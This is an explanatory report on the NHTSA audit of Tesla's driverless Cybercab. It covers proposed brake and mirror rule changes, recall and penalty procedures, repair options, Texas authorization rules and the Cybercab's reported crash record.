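The White House budget office reviews significant rules before NHTSA publishes them. The office received the braking proposal on 6 May, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *NHTSA Sends FMVSS Update for ADS NPRM to OMB* (2026), and the same blog's *OMB Approves NHTSA FMVSS 135 ADS NPMR* (2026) reported its approval on 13 June. NHTSA published the proposal 13 days later. The office did not review the gear-display proposal because it was not significant enough.

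After the comment period, NHTSA must consider the comments, decide whether to change the proposed text, and publish a final rule that explains its choices. The budget office may review a significant rule again at this stage. If NHTSA responds to the comments by adopting a rule quite different from its proposal, it may have to ask for comments again.

The Safety Act normally requires a final rule to take effect between 180 days and one year after it is issued, but NHTSA can choose another date if it finds good cause and explains why that date is in the public interest. NHTSA proposed to make the gear-display change effective immediately, since manufacturers do not need time to stop installing equipment. It proposed to wait about six months for the wiper and defroster changes.

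Opponents can then ask NHTSA to reconsider, or go to a federal appeals court within 59 days of the order. Neither step automatically suspends the rule, but a court can suspend it. In the main precedent, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected NHTSA's repeal of a requirement for air bags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not adequately explained the repeal. NHTSA can defend the braking rule more easily because it would keep the stopping distances, but a court would expect the agency to answer the point about first responders.

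Past rules suggest that "the coming months" is optimistic. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA published 14 final rules on 3 June 2026 to remove obsolete text. It had proposed them in May 2025, so even these simple changes took about a year. The 2022 crash-protection rule took about two. At that pace, NHTSA would finish the braking rule between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the mirror rule later. The agency is treating automated vehicles as a priority and may well move faster, but Tesla planned its first private deliveries for December 2026.

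### Would a new rule cure the cars already built?

Changing the standards would probably not make Cybercabs built before the change compliant. Under the Safety Act, a car must meet the standards in force when it was built. NHTSA's labelling regulation likewise requires the label to declare that the vehicle conforms to the standards in effect on its date of manufacture.

Suppose Tesla built one Cybercab in September 2026 and an identical one in September 2027, and new brake and mirror rules took effect in between. If the old rules required a pedal and mirrors, the first car's certificate was wrong when Tesla issued it and would still be wrong. The second car could comply without a design change.

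NHTSA probably could not solve this by backdating the new rules. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an agency may make retroactive rules only if Congress has clearly given it that power. The Safety Act requires the effective date of a standard to be later than the date NHTSA issues it. Even an "immediate" rule would take effect on publication, and the proposal on wipers and defrosters would cover only vehicles built on or after its effective date.

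If the standards change, Tesla might have an argument for selling cars it built before the change. The Act forbids selling a car unless it complies with "the standard", which by then would no longer require a pedal. But this reading would let a manufacturer stockpile noncompliant cars until the rules changed, and it does not fit the wording of the label.

A new rule could still help Tesla with the older cars in practice. A manufacturer can ask NHTSA to excuse it from a recall if a noncompliance is inconsequential to safety, and Tesla could point out that the agency had found the pedal unnecessary. Tesla could also seek an exemption for existing cars under the interim rule of July 2026. Both routes require NHTSA's agreement and become harder to use as the number of older cars grows.

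### Do the proposals show that the present rules bind the Cybercab?

Tesla's position would be stronger if the new rules only clarified the old ones. A clarification explains what a rule has meant all along, so it would support Tesla's certification of the cars it has already built.

Some descriptions of the rulemakings can be read this way. National Law Review described the first three, which NHTSA announced in September 2025, as efforts to clarify whether certain standards apply to driverless vehicles. *Modernization of FMVSS No. 135 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, a summary by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, says the braking proposal would "distinguish how regulations apply" to vehicles with and without manual controls. It also uses the word "clarify", but for the standard's definitions, warning lights, performance requirements and test procedures.

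NHTSA has mostly spoken as if the existing standards do restrict vehicles like the Cybercab. In the agency's announcement of the first three rulemakings, its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, spoke of "removing these requirements". To justify an immediate effective date for the gear-display change, NHTSA wrote that the rule would "relieve a restriction", which makes sense only if a restriction exists. In the same notice, it predicted that without the change, makers of these vehicles would seek exemptions rather than install the display. It did not suggest that they could certify the vehicles without the display.

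These statements would not decide the matter in court. Since *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges have deferred to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation only if the text is still genuinely ambiguous after they have tried to interpret it themselves. Tesla could benefit from that where the wording is unclear, but is unlikely to on the brake pedal, where the wording is clearer. The braking proposal would therefore change the law on foot controls, while some of the other proposals may only settle questions that the old wording left open.

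### Bills in Congress

Congress could help Tesla by raising the limit on exempt vehicles or by changing the Safety Act. In 2017 the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in steps from 2,500 vehicles a year to 100,000. The Senate never voted on its own version. A House bill with the same name, introduced early in 2026, would raise the limit to 90,000. It would also require developers to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that their system is safe, and would restrict the states' power to set their own rules.

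Sidley reported in June 2026 that Congress was still considering legislation on automated vehicles. The limit was still 2,500 when Axios covered the Cybercab's launch in September.

An allowance of 90,000 would make an exemption much more attractive to Tesla for the next year or two. It would be too small for Musk's long-term plans, since a factory making one Cybercab every 10 seconds without stopping would use it up in about ten and a half days. A higher limit also wouldn't validate Tesla's existing certificate, because the company would still have to apply for an exemption and NHTSA would have to grant it.

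NHTSA withdrew its plan for a national programme, AV STEP, on 26 June 2026, the day it published the braking proposal. The programme, proposed in January 2025, would have offered companies a route to exemptions in return for reporting and public disclosure. Crowell & Moring reports that NHTSA expected few companies to join, because the programme was voluntary and carmakers had complained that the paperwork would outweigh the benefits.

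## What can NHTSA do if the certification was wrong?

NHTSA has to judge the Cybercab by its present standards until it changes them. The agency can close the audit, negotiate terms with Tesla, or decide that the cars do not comply and order a recall. The government can also seek civil penalties and ask a court to stop Tesla from selling the cars or putting more of them into service. For 1,000 cars, the maximum penalty at one violation per car is about $28 million, which a company of Tesla's size could easily pay. A recall of cars sold to customers could cost far more, because the law does not cap its cost and there is no obvious way to repair a car designed without a brake pedal.

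### From the audit to a recall order

NHTSA may first want more information. Under section 30166 of the Safety Act, in the U.S. Code (2022), it can send further orders, examine Tesla's records, hold hearings and summon witnesses. After giving written notice, its staff can inspect a factory or premises where a company is holding cars for sale. They may impound a vehicle only after an accident, and for no more than 72 hours, so NHTSA can't use this power to take the taxis off the road.

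How much testing NHTSA needs depends on the requirement. An inspector can see whether a car has a foot control or mirrors, but a laboratory would need Tesla's help to measure stopping distance or stability.

NHTSA can close the investigation at any point, and it closed the Zoox audit without deciding whether the vehicles had ever complied. If it concludes that the Cybercab fails a standard, it will probably first ask Tesla to recall the cars. A manufacturer that decides in good faith that its vehicle does not comply must report this within five working days, according to NHTSA's *Public Hearing To Determine Whether Wildfire Has Met Remedy Requirements* (2012), a notice from an earlier brake case. Tesla is unlikely to make that decision while it stands by its certification.

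NHTSA would then have to use the formal procedure in section 30118 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*. The procedure starts with an initial decision that the car does not comply. NHTSA must immediately send the manufacturer this decision and the information behind it, and publish a notice in the Federal Register. Anyone interested can ask for the same information, except for confidential material. An initial decision could give the public its first detailed account of the case, even if Tesla's answer stayed secret.

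Before NHTSA makes a final decision, it must let Tesla and anyone else interested present evidence and arguments. A manufacturer accused of selling cars with a *defect* may argue that the defect does not affect safety. For a *noncompliance*, the statute mentions only the argument that the car complies. Tesla therefore could not defeat a final decision on the missing pedal just by showing that the Cybercab stops safely without one, though it could make that argument in a separate petition. If NHTSA still found a noncompliance after hearing the arguments, it would have to order Tesla to notify owners and provide a remedy.

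The agency completed this procedure in less than a month in a case about air bag inflators, issuing its initial decision on 2 April 2026 and its final decision on 29 April, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. But NHTSA's *Final Decision* describes inflators that unknown importers had brought into the country, probably illegally, and that had ruptured in 12 vehicles. The Cybercab audit did not begin with an injury, and Tesla would almost certainly use its right to respond.

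### What the government would have to prove

Tesla could also refuse a recall order and make the government sue, as Chrysler did in the 1990s. In July 1995 NHTSA hired a laboratory to test the seat-belt anchorages of a Chrysler Cirrus, which had to withstand 3,000 pounds of force for ten seconds. One anchorage failed at 2,829 pounds. The laboratory had placed a metal block representing a person's pelvis away from the seat back, while Chrysler had placed it against the seat back in its own test. The standard did not specify either position.

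NHTSA issued a final decision against Chrysler in June 1996, covering about 91,000 cars. A district court ordered the recall in February 1998, but an appeals court reversed the order that October, more than three years after the failed test. Edwards (1998), in *United States of America v. Chrysler Corporation*, wrote that a recall deprives a company of property just as a fine does, so NHTSA had to give Chrysler fair notice of what the standard required. Notice was fair if a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's expectations with "ascertainable certainty".

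To win a recall case against Tesla, the government would therefore need to prove that the Cybercab fails an applicable standard and that Tesla had fair notice of the requirement. Its position on the foot control is strong, because the Cybercab lacks the required part and NHTSA had published its view of such cars six years before the launch. In the Chrysler case, the company had fitted the required part, and the dispute was over an unstated detail of the test. Tesla has a better fair-notice argument about mirrors, because NHTSA told Google in 2016 that software, rather than a driver, might receive the view.

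Penalties for selling noncompliant cars or issuing a false certificate also depend on whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. In Chrysler's case, the district court found that the company had taken reasonable care and so had not violated section 30112 or 30115, but it still ordered the recall. Tesla could likewise avoid penalties and still have to recall its cars.

It is less clear who has the burden of proof. Edwards wrote that NHTSA must show that a reasonably careful company would have known of the noncompliance. But section 30112 protects a person who *establishes* that they took reasonable care and had no reason to know, which suggests that the burden is on the manufacturer. Tesla's confidential test records and legal analysis would matter a great deal in deciding whether it should have known.

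| Step | Section of the Safety Act | What the government needs | Effect on Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
| More questions and inspections | 30166 | A purpose connected with enforcing the Act | Must answer and open its records |
| Initial decision | 30118(a) | Information pointing to a noncompliance | Public notice, but no recall yet |
| Final decision and recall order | 30118(b) | A noncompliance with an applicable standard, of which Tesla had fair notice | Must notify owners and provide a remedy under sections 30119 and 30120 |
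| Injunction | 30163 | A violation of the Act, or a decision that unsold cars do not comply | Must stop the conduct that the court forbids |
| Civil penalty | 30165 | A violation, which for sale and certification also depends on reasonable care | Pays up to the maximum below |

### How the penalties add up

The maximum civil penalty is currently $27,874 per violation, according to the eCFR's *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026). Each vehicle counts as a separate violation, and the maximum for a related series of violations is $139,356,994. Congress set these maximums at $21,000 and $105 million, and agencies normally raise them every year for inflation. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (Vought, 2026) explains that agencies did not raise them in 2026 because a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the necessary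 price data, so the 2025 amounts still apply.

For the 1,000 cars that NHTSA estimates the audit covers, one violation per car would bring a maximum penalty of

1,000 × $27,874 = $27,874,000.

The government might argue that Tesla broke the law twice with each car, by putting a noncompliant vehicle into commerce and by issuing a false certificate for it. If a court agreed, the maximum penalty would double to $55,748,000. The regulation does not directly address this combination, so a court might instead treat both as one violation per vehicle.

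The total also depends on which cars count. The ban covers introducing cars into commerce and manufacturing them for sale, so Tesla might argue that a car still parked at the factory and meant for its own taxi fleet isn't covered. Gear Live noted that Texas records listed only 45 Cybercabs in September, but WardsAuto reported that Tesla's Texas plant can build more than 125,000 a year. The table assumes one violation per car and compares the maximum penalty with the cost of refunding the $29,990 price in full.

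| Number of cars | Maximum penalty | Penalty per car | Full refunds, if Tesla had sold them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | $1.25 million | $27,874 | $1.35 million |
| 1,000 | $27.9 million | $27,874 | $30.0 million |
| 5,000 | $139.4 million | $27,871 | $150.0 million |
| 125,000 | $139.4 million | $1,115 | $3.75 billion |

Tesla would reach the maximum penalty at 5,000 cars, or at 2,500 if a court counted two violations for each. Further cars in the same series would not increase it. At 125,000 cars, the penalty per car would be less than 4% of the car's price. The cost of refunds has no such limit, so the risk of a recall should matter more to Tesla as sales grow.

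NHTSA can settle for less than the maximum penalty, but it must consider factors listed in section 30165, including the risk of injury, the number of vehicles, the size of the company and what the company knew about its obligations. The lack of a known injury from the missing controls would help Tesla, but its size and the agency's published statements about brake pedals would not. If NHTSA and Tesla could not agree on an amount, the government would have to sue to collect a penalty.

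### Stopping sales and the taxi service

A recall order requires Tesla to offer a remedy, but it doesn't forbid owners to use their cars. To stop Tesla from selling or deploying Cybercabs, the Attorney General can seek an injunction under section 30163. That section allows a suit to stop any violation of the Act. It also allows a suit to stop the sale or introduction of a noncompliant vehicle, if the decision that the vehicle doesn't comply comes before the first retail purchase.

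Before the government sues for an injunction, NHTSA must normally warn the company, listen to its views and give it a reasonable chance to comply. It need not offer that chance if the violation was knowing and wilful. A court can grant an injunction even if the agency gave no warning. The government could sue in Texas, where Tesla builds the cars, or in another district where the company does business.

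An injunction could clearly prevent Tesla from adding noncompliant cars to its fleet. Whether a court would remove taxis already in service is less certain. Tesla could argue that the Act bans *introducing* a car into commerce and that it had already introduced these. The government could reply that no retail customer has bought them, and that Tesla would otherwise profit from its own violation. The Act also bars dealers and rental companies from selling or renting out recalled cars before they are repaired, but a taxi ride may not count as a rental.

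### Repair, replacement or refund

Under section 30120 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer must remedy a noncompliance free of charge when an owner brings in the car. It may repair the car, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the price minus a reasonable amount for depreciation. If a repair takes too long, the manufacturer must replace the car or refund the price. A repair is presumed to have taken too long if the car is not fixed within 60 days, unless the manufacturer shows otherwise or NHTSA allows more time.

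Some repairs need only a software update. In 2025 Tesla recalled cars whose parking lights were too bright under FMVSS 108 and fixed them with an over-the-air update, according to NHTSA. An update could also add warnings or a rearview image to the Cybercab's touchscreen, but it can't add equipment that a standard requires.

| Possible noncompliance | What a repair might involve | Could software be enough? |
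|---|---|---|
| Brake warning and gear display | Show the information on the touchscreen | Probably |
| Rearview image | Show the camera's view on the touchscreen | Probably, if a passenger can count as the "vehicle operator" |
| Turn signal cancelling and headlamp beams | Add touchscreen controls for passengers | Perhaps, since the rules mention a steering wheel and a driver |
| Mirrors | Fit an inside mirror and one on the driver's side | No |
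| Foot control for the brakes | Fit a pedal that activates the brakes | No |

Tesla could perhaps fit a pedal that sends an electronic signal to the brakes, since the standard does not specify a mechanical connection. It would have to install the pedal securely and show that the car could meet all the stopping requirements with it.

But a pedal could create new legal problems. If a brake pedal alone counted as a manual driving control under the 2022 crash-protection rule, the seat behind it would have to meet the requirements for a driver's seat. Like the on-screen joystick, the pedal might also keep the car from benefiting from NHTSA's proposed new standards.

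Replacement would not be much easier, because an identical Cybercab would have the same fault. Tesla would need to offer a compliant version or another car that NHTSA accepted as reasonably equivalent. A buyer who wanted a car without a steering wheel might not consider a Model Y equivalent. A refund would be simpler, but section 30120 mentions only the purchase price, so it is unclear whether owners could also recover what they had paid for the software subscription.

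These remedies are designed for customers. Where Tesla owns the taxi, it would have no customer to notify or refund, and it could modify or retire the cars without persuading anyone to bring them in. Private owners would receive a letter describing the fault, the risk and the free remedy, but could ignore it and keep using the car. Tesla can therefore correct a mistake much more reliably before it sells Cybercabs than afterwards.

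NHTSA can request a recall when a repair fails, as it did with Wildfire Motors, a small Ohio importer. In 2009 the agency tested one of the company's Chinese-built three-wheelers, which could not stop from 30 mph within the required 54 feet. Wildfire said the brakes were out of adjustment. Its staff adjusted them in September 2010, but the vehicle failed again. NHTSA formally requested a recall in December 2011, and Wildfire started one the next month, more than two years after the agency first told it of the problem.

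Wildfire chose to repair the vehicles, but by August 2012 it had not repaired any of the 197 in the recall. NHTSA scheduled a public hearing for October on whether the company had met its obligations. The case led to an administrative order requiring Wildfire to buy the vehicles back. In a later letter, NHTSA threatened an injunction and substantial penalties because the company had stopped filing its progress reports.

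The agency still enforces brake standards against small manufacturers. A 2026 recall requires Fly, an electric moped company, to replace the brakes on its Fly 10 or buy the mopeds back. In a federal test, the moped took 83.8 feet to stop from 38 mph, nearly 11% farther than the standard allows, according to Electrek. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reported that federal authorities had never tested a Fly product until the news site bought a similar model and paid a laboratory to test it. Once private owners have Cybercabs, outsiders could also buy one and pay for a test.

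Both companies' vehicles took too long to stop. If the Cybercab stops within the required distance and lacks only the pedal, Tesla can argue that its violation is far less dangerous.

### Asking NHTSA to excuse the noncompliance

Tesla could make that argument in a petition for a decision that the noncompliance is "inconsequential to motor vehicle safety". NHTSA must publish the petition and invite comments. If NHTSA agrees, sections 30118(d) and 30120(h) require it to excuse Tesla from notifying owners and providing a remedy.

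NHTSA granted several such petitions in December 2025. NHTSA's *ElectraMeccanica Vehicles Corp., Grant of Petition for Decision of Inconsequential Noncompliance* (2025) concerned a standard on tires, rims and load information, in a case that dated from 2019 according to its docket number. NHTSA's *Volkswagen Group of America, Inc., Grant of Petition* (2025) resolved a case from 2020. If a Cybercab petition took as long, NHTSA might well change the brake standard before deciding the petition.

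A missing brake pedal is a bigger departure from the rules than a wrong label. Tesla could cite NHTSA's proposal to drop the pedal requirement for driverless cars, and opponents could repeat their objections to that proposal. ElectraMeccanica and Volkswagen had both determined that their vehicles did not comply, but Tesla would contradict its own certification if it did the same. It could try to avoid this by waiting for NHTSA's initial decision and then arguing that any noncompliance was harmless.

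Even a successful petition would not make the cars legal to sell. NHTSA excused Toyota from recalling 661 electric cars with the wrong weight on their tire labels, but it did not lift the ban on selling affected cars that dealers still had. The ban also covered introducing them into commerce, according to PRIA's *Toyota Dodges Recall for 661 EVs' Tire Label Errors*. A petition could therefore protect Tesla from having to buy back Cybercabs it had already sold, but it would not allow Tesla to sell more of them.

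Tesla would need compliant cars or an exemption for future sales and paid rides. It can still apply for an exemption, even for cars it has already built. While it waited for a decision, it might have to give free rides under a demonstration exemption, as Zoox did. Terms like Zoox's would also end Tesla's plan to sell Cybercabs to the public.

### Enforcement or settlement

The clear wording of the foot-control requirement favours enforcement. So does the risk that other manufacturers would have less reason to apply for exemptions if NHTSA let Tesla operate without limits like those on Zoox. Private sales make enforcement more urgent. The April inflator order shows that the agency's current leaders are willing to use a power that had gone unused for decades, though that case faced much less political opposition.

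NHTSA has other reasons to settle. It supports automated vehicles, and when it announced the audit it said it wanted the United States to keep its global lead in them. The administration might find it awkward to make Tesla install pedals or buy back cars when NHTSA itself considers pedals unnecessary in such vehicles. The agency would also risk losing in court on the less clear requirements, such as those for mirrors.

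Tesla has reasons to settle too. Customers may hesitate to buy a car that might be recalled, and conceding would cost less while the fleet is still within the 2,500-vehicle limit. But Tesla may prefer to defend its certificate and wait for the new rules.

A settlement could combine an exemption for the existing cars with a reduced penalty, regular reports to NHTSA and a pause in private sales. The Act does not require NHTSA to settle on those terms, and Tesla might reject them. If the government sued instead, NHTSA might drop the pedal requirement for new driverless cars before the case ended. Chrysler's case took almost 29 months from filing to the appeals court's decision. At that pace, a suit filed against Tesla in January 2027 would end in mid-2029.

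## Would meeting the standards show that the Cybercab drives safely?

Meeting the federal standards would not show that the Cybercab drives safely, because they cover a car's equipment and physical performance, not how well a person or a computer drives it. NHTSA oversees driving software through its power over safety defects and through crash reports. Texas requires an authorization, which it grants based on the operator's own written statement. There is little public evidence on the Cybercab's driving. Eight crashes had been reported by mid-November, only four of them in driverless cars, and there is no public mileage figure from which to calculate a crash rate.

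### What the standards leave out

The brake test in FMVSS 135 doesn't measure the time before braking begins, when a driver has to notice a child in the road and decide to stop. At 30 mph a car covers about 13 metres every second, so a car whose software recognised the child a second late could hit them even if its brakes easily passed the test.

Other standards have similar gaps. FMVSS 108 requires headlamps and turn signals, but it doesn't test whether the car signals before a turn or stops at a red light. FMVSS 104 requires wipers, but it doesn't test whether software can interpret camera images in the rain. States fill these gaps for human drivers with a driving test, but neither NHTSA nor Texas requires the Cybercab's software to pass one.

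The audit of Tesla's certificate will not show how well the Cybercab drives, because a car can meet every standard and still drive badly. One of Tesla's robotaxis crashed through bollards in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms*. The Cybercab was not yet in service, so the car was presumably a Model Y, which has pedals and mirrors. A Cybercab could also drive better than any human without having the foot control that FMVSS 135 requires.

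### Defects in driving software

Under the Safety Act, NHTSA can order a recall for a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, even if the car meets every standard. A defect can be in a car's performance as well as its parts, and NHTSA applies this to software, as it did in the Autopilot investigation.

A defect in how a car drives is harder to prove than a missing pedal. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a federal appeals court held that a component is defective if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation. NHTSA therefore usually needs to find a pattern of errors, which it can do only once the cars are on the road. In June 2025, days after Tesla's robotaxi service began with Model Ys, NHTSA asked the company about online videos that appeared to show one car in the wrong lane and another speeding, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Contacts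 Tesla on Robotaxi Issues Seen in Online Videos* (2025).

One open defect case names the Cybercab. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted speed limit in active school zones. The agency opened it for review on 9 October as DP26010, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). NHTSA is deciding only whether to grant the petition, which would start an investigation. The Safety Act gives the agency 120 days from receipt to decide, which would end on 21 January 2027.

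NHTSA counted one complaint, three social media videos, and no crashes or injuries. The complaint is probably the petition itself, which linked to the videos, so all four reports may come from one person's submission. The case covers both Model Ys and Cybercabs, and NHTSA did not say which model appears in the videos. It estimated the combined total at 1,000 vehicles, the same number it had given in September for Cybercabs alone, so at least one of the estimates must be very rough.

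If the allegation is true, good brakes would only partly make up for the speeding. Suppose the limit outside a school is 20 mph and the software drives at 35. The formula in FMVSS 135 allows a car about 9.4 metres to stop from 20 mph and 24.7 metres from 35 mph. Even with brakes that comply, the speeding car could need 2.6 times the distance to stop.

### Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

A much larger defect case concerns the supervised version of Full Self-Driving, which Tesla sells in its ordinary cars. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA often takes this step before seeking a recall, but Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving gets latest bit of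 scrutiny from NHTSA* (2026) notes that it does not guarantee one.

By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software had failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or had warned the driver only immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency found more crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each the software had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believed limitations in Tesla's data could have led the company to report too few crashes.

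In July NHTSA asked how far the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare, and requested material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) describes the document as relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in 2021.

The case is only indirectly relevant to the Cybercab, which was not on the March list of models. Much of it concerns warnings to a human driver, which are little use to a passenger who can't steer or brake. But the Cybercab also relies on cameras and runs very similar software. If glare or dust blinds the cameras, the Cybercab has to detect this and respond without a driver's help. The investigation gives reason to doubt that it always can, but does not show how often it fails.

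The case also leaves out ordinary rain and darkness, which NHTSA treats as conditions that a car may overcome with wipers and headlights. Night driving has become more important since the launch because Tesla has dropped an 11 p.m. curfew on its Austin service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

### Crashes and miles

According to the City of Austin, NHTSA's standing order requires crash reports within one day, five days or about 45 days, depending on severity. The public data therefore lag behind the crashes, especially minor ones.

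Loynds describes eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars in Austin, and the other four involved supervised cars with steering wheels and pedals, in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. The driverless cars were going no faster than about 5 mph, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same crashes.

The two accounts differ on injuries. Loynds describes a 5 mph crash in Austin that caused a minor injury and a hospital visit, but Webtekno reports that both injury crashes happened during higher-speed tests with a driver. It is unclear, then, whether anyone has been injured in a crash of a driverless Cybercab.

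Mileage is available only for Tesla's robotaxi fleet as a whole. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports 24 crashes of driverless robotaxis in nearly 2 million miles through September. Fortune (2026) earlier reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, when the robotaxis were Model Ys with safety monitors aboard.

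| Fleet | Reported crashes | Miles driven | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis with safety monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | about 800,000 | about 57,000 |
| Driverless robotaxis, late January to September 2026 | 24 | nearly 2 million | about 83,000 |
| Driverless Cybercabs | 4 | unknown | unknown |
| Supervised Cybercabs with manual controls | 4 | unknown | unknown |

The driverless fleet has a better average than the earlier one, but Motorhead argues that the trend is getting worse because 15 of the 24 crashes happened in August and September. Monthly mileage would show how much of that increase came from extra driving.

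Comparisons with human drivers are also uncertain. Fortune calculated that the driverless fleet crashed roughly three times as often as people do, using Tesla's benchmark of a minor collision every 229,000 miles, or six times as often, using a benchmark of a crash every 500,000 miles that it attributed to NHTSA. But the robotaxi reports include an impact at 0.4 mph, and human drivers rarely report anything so minor. Tesla's benchmark is also open to question, because a June letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026) criticised "serious statistical problems" in its safety data.

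The reports also include crashes that other people caused. EVwire (2026), which takes a more favourable view of Tesla, counted 17 robotaxi crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, at an average speed of 5.9 mph. In several, another vehicle hit a stationary Tesla. EVwire reported no crashes in June 2026, while Motorhead counted three. The counts may differ because some reports arrived late.

By Motorhead's count, five of the 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes since July 2025 happened while a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed on its own before the operator took over. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. The crashes show that Tesla's software sometimes needs a human to take over, and that remote driving carries its own risk.

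Most of the fleet evidence comes from Model Ys. They were involved in at least 20 of the 24 crashes, since driverless Cybercabs have had only four. The Model Y record is useful because the two models run similar software, but it cannot show how often the Cybercab crashes.

Passengers' accounts are more direct but weaker evidence. Potter's *Jeremy Clarkson Exposes Alarming Flaws During Tesla Cybercab Ride* reports that Clarkson, a British broadcaster, wrote in a newspaper column that a Cybercab ran red lights, braked for obstacles that weren't there and drove past several suitable places to stop at the end of the trip. This is one person's recollection, but if it is accurate, the car made serious driving errors that no FMVSS test would have caught.

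### What Texas checks

Under Texas's current law on driverless vehicles, *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, the automated driving system is legally the car's operator, and any traffic ticket goes to the company authorized to run it. Police could therefore ticket Tesla if a Cybercab sped past a school, whatever NHTSA decides about the petition.

Since 28 May 2026, a company has needed an authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry passengers commercially without a human driver. The company must state in writing that its vehicles:

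- can obey traffic law
- have a recording device
- have a driving system that complies with federal law
- can reach a safe stop if that system fails
- are registered and insured.

It must also certify that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. If the application meets these requirements, TxDMV must approve it. The law does not require a driving test, and the authorization never expires. Tesla Robotaxi, LLC, was on the state's list of authorized operators on the first day of enforcement, according to EVMagz (2026).

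The federal dispute could affect this authorization. If NHTSA decided that the Cybercab doesn't meet a federal standard, Tesla might have to correct its statement to Texas within 30 days. But the law requires the *driving system* to meet the federal standards, and Tesla could argue that a brake pedal is not part of that system.

TxDMV has limited power to act on bad driving. It can suspend or restrict an authorization on safety grounds only if a vehicle is in unsafe condition and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) explains that serious bodily injury means death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, or lasting loss of a bodily function. A series of 5 mph bumps would probably not qualify, but repeated speeding past schools might. TxDMV must first give the company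 time to correct the problem. If the company later requests a hearing and none takes place within 60 days of the final decision, the authorization automatically resumes.

Texas law bars cities from regulating automated vehicles, so they cannot add their own safety requirements. Privately owned Cybercabs will face even less state oversight than the taxis. According to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, an individual who owns an automated vehicle for personal use does not need an authorization.

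### When a Cybercab stops in the road

Texas law defines the safe stop it requires, a "minimal risk condition", as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision. A car that stops in a traffic lane might meet that definition and still block an ambulance. The passengers can get out, but they have no steering wheel or pedals to move the car with.

Police and firefighters start by phoning Tesla. They can ask the company to immobilise the car and may be able to talk to its staff through speakers on the pillar behind the door. Tesla also tells them to chock the wheels, because the car is quiet and could still move.

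According to Gizmodo, the manual mostly relies on Tesla to clear the road by moving the car remotely. Emergency workers can also ask to drive it a short distance themselves. Under the plan quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*, they must be in uniform and show identification to a camera on the car before a Tesla representative unlocks the controls on the touchscreen. Chemello (2026) warned in *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem* that the screen might not work for a firefighter with gloved or dirty hands, or after the car is damaged.

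If neither method works, crews may have to push the car and turn its front wheels by hand. Tesla's rescue sheet tells them to make sure the car is in neutral first. A tow crew can attach a winch through both tow straps, but Tesla's instructions appear to reserve the on-board controls for uniformed emergency workers.

MarketScale points out that these procedures have to work during a power loss or network outage, when remote help may be unavailable. If a car has a steering wheel and pedals, emergency crews have the option of driving it themselves. According to Land Line, a Waymo stopped across a road in Austin on 1 March 2026 and blocked crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it. With a Cybercab, the officer would have had to contact Tesla and pass an identity check before driving it away.
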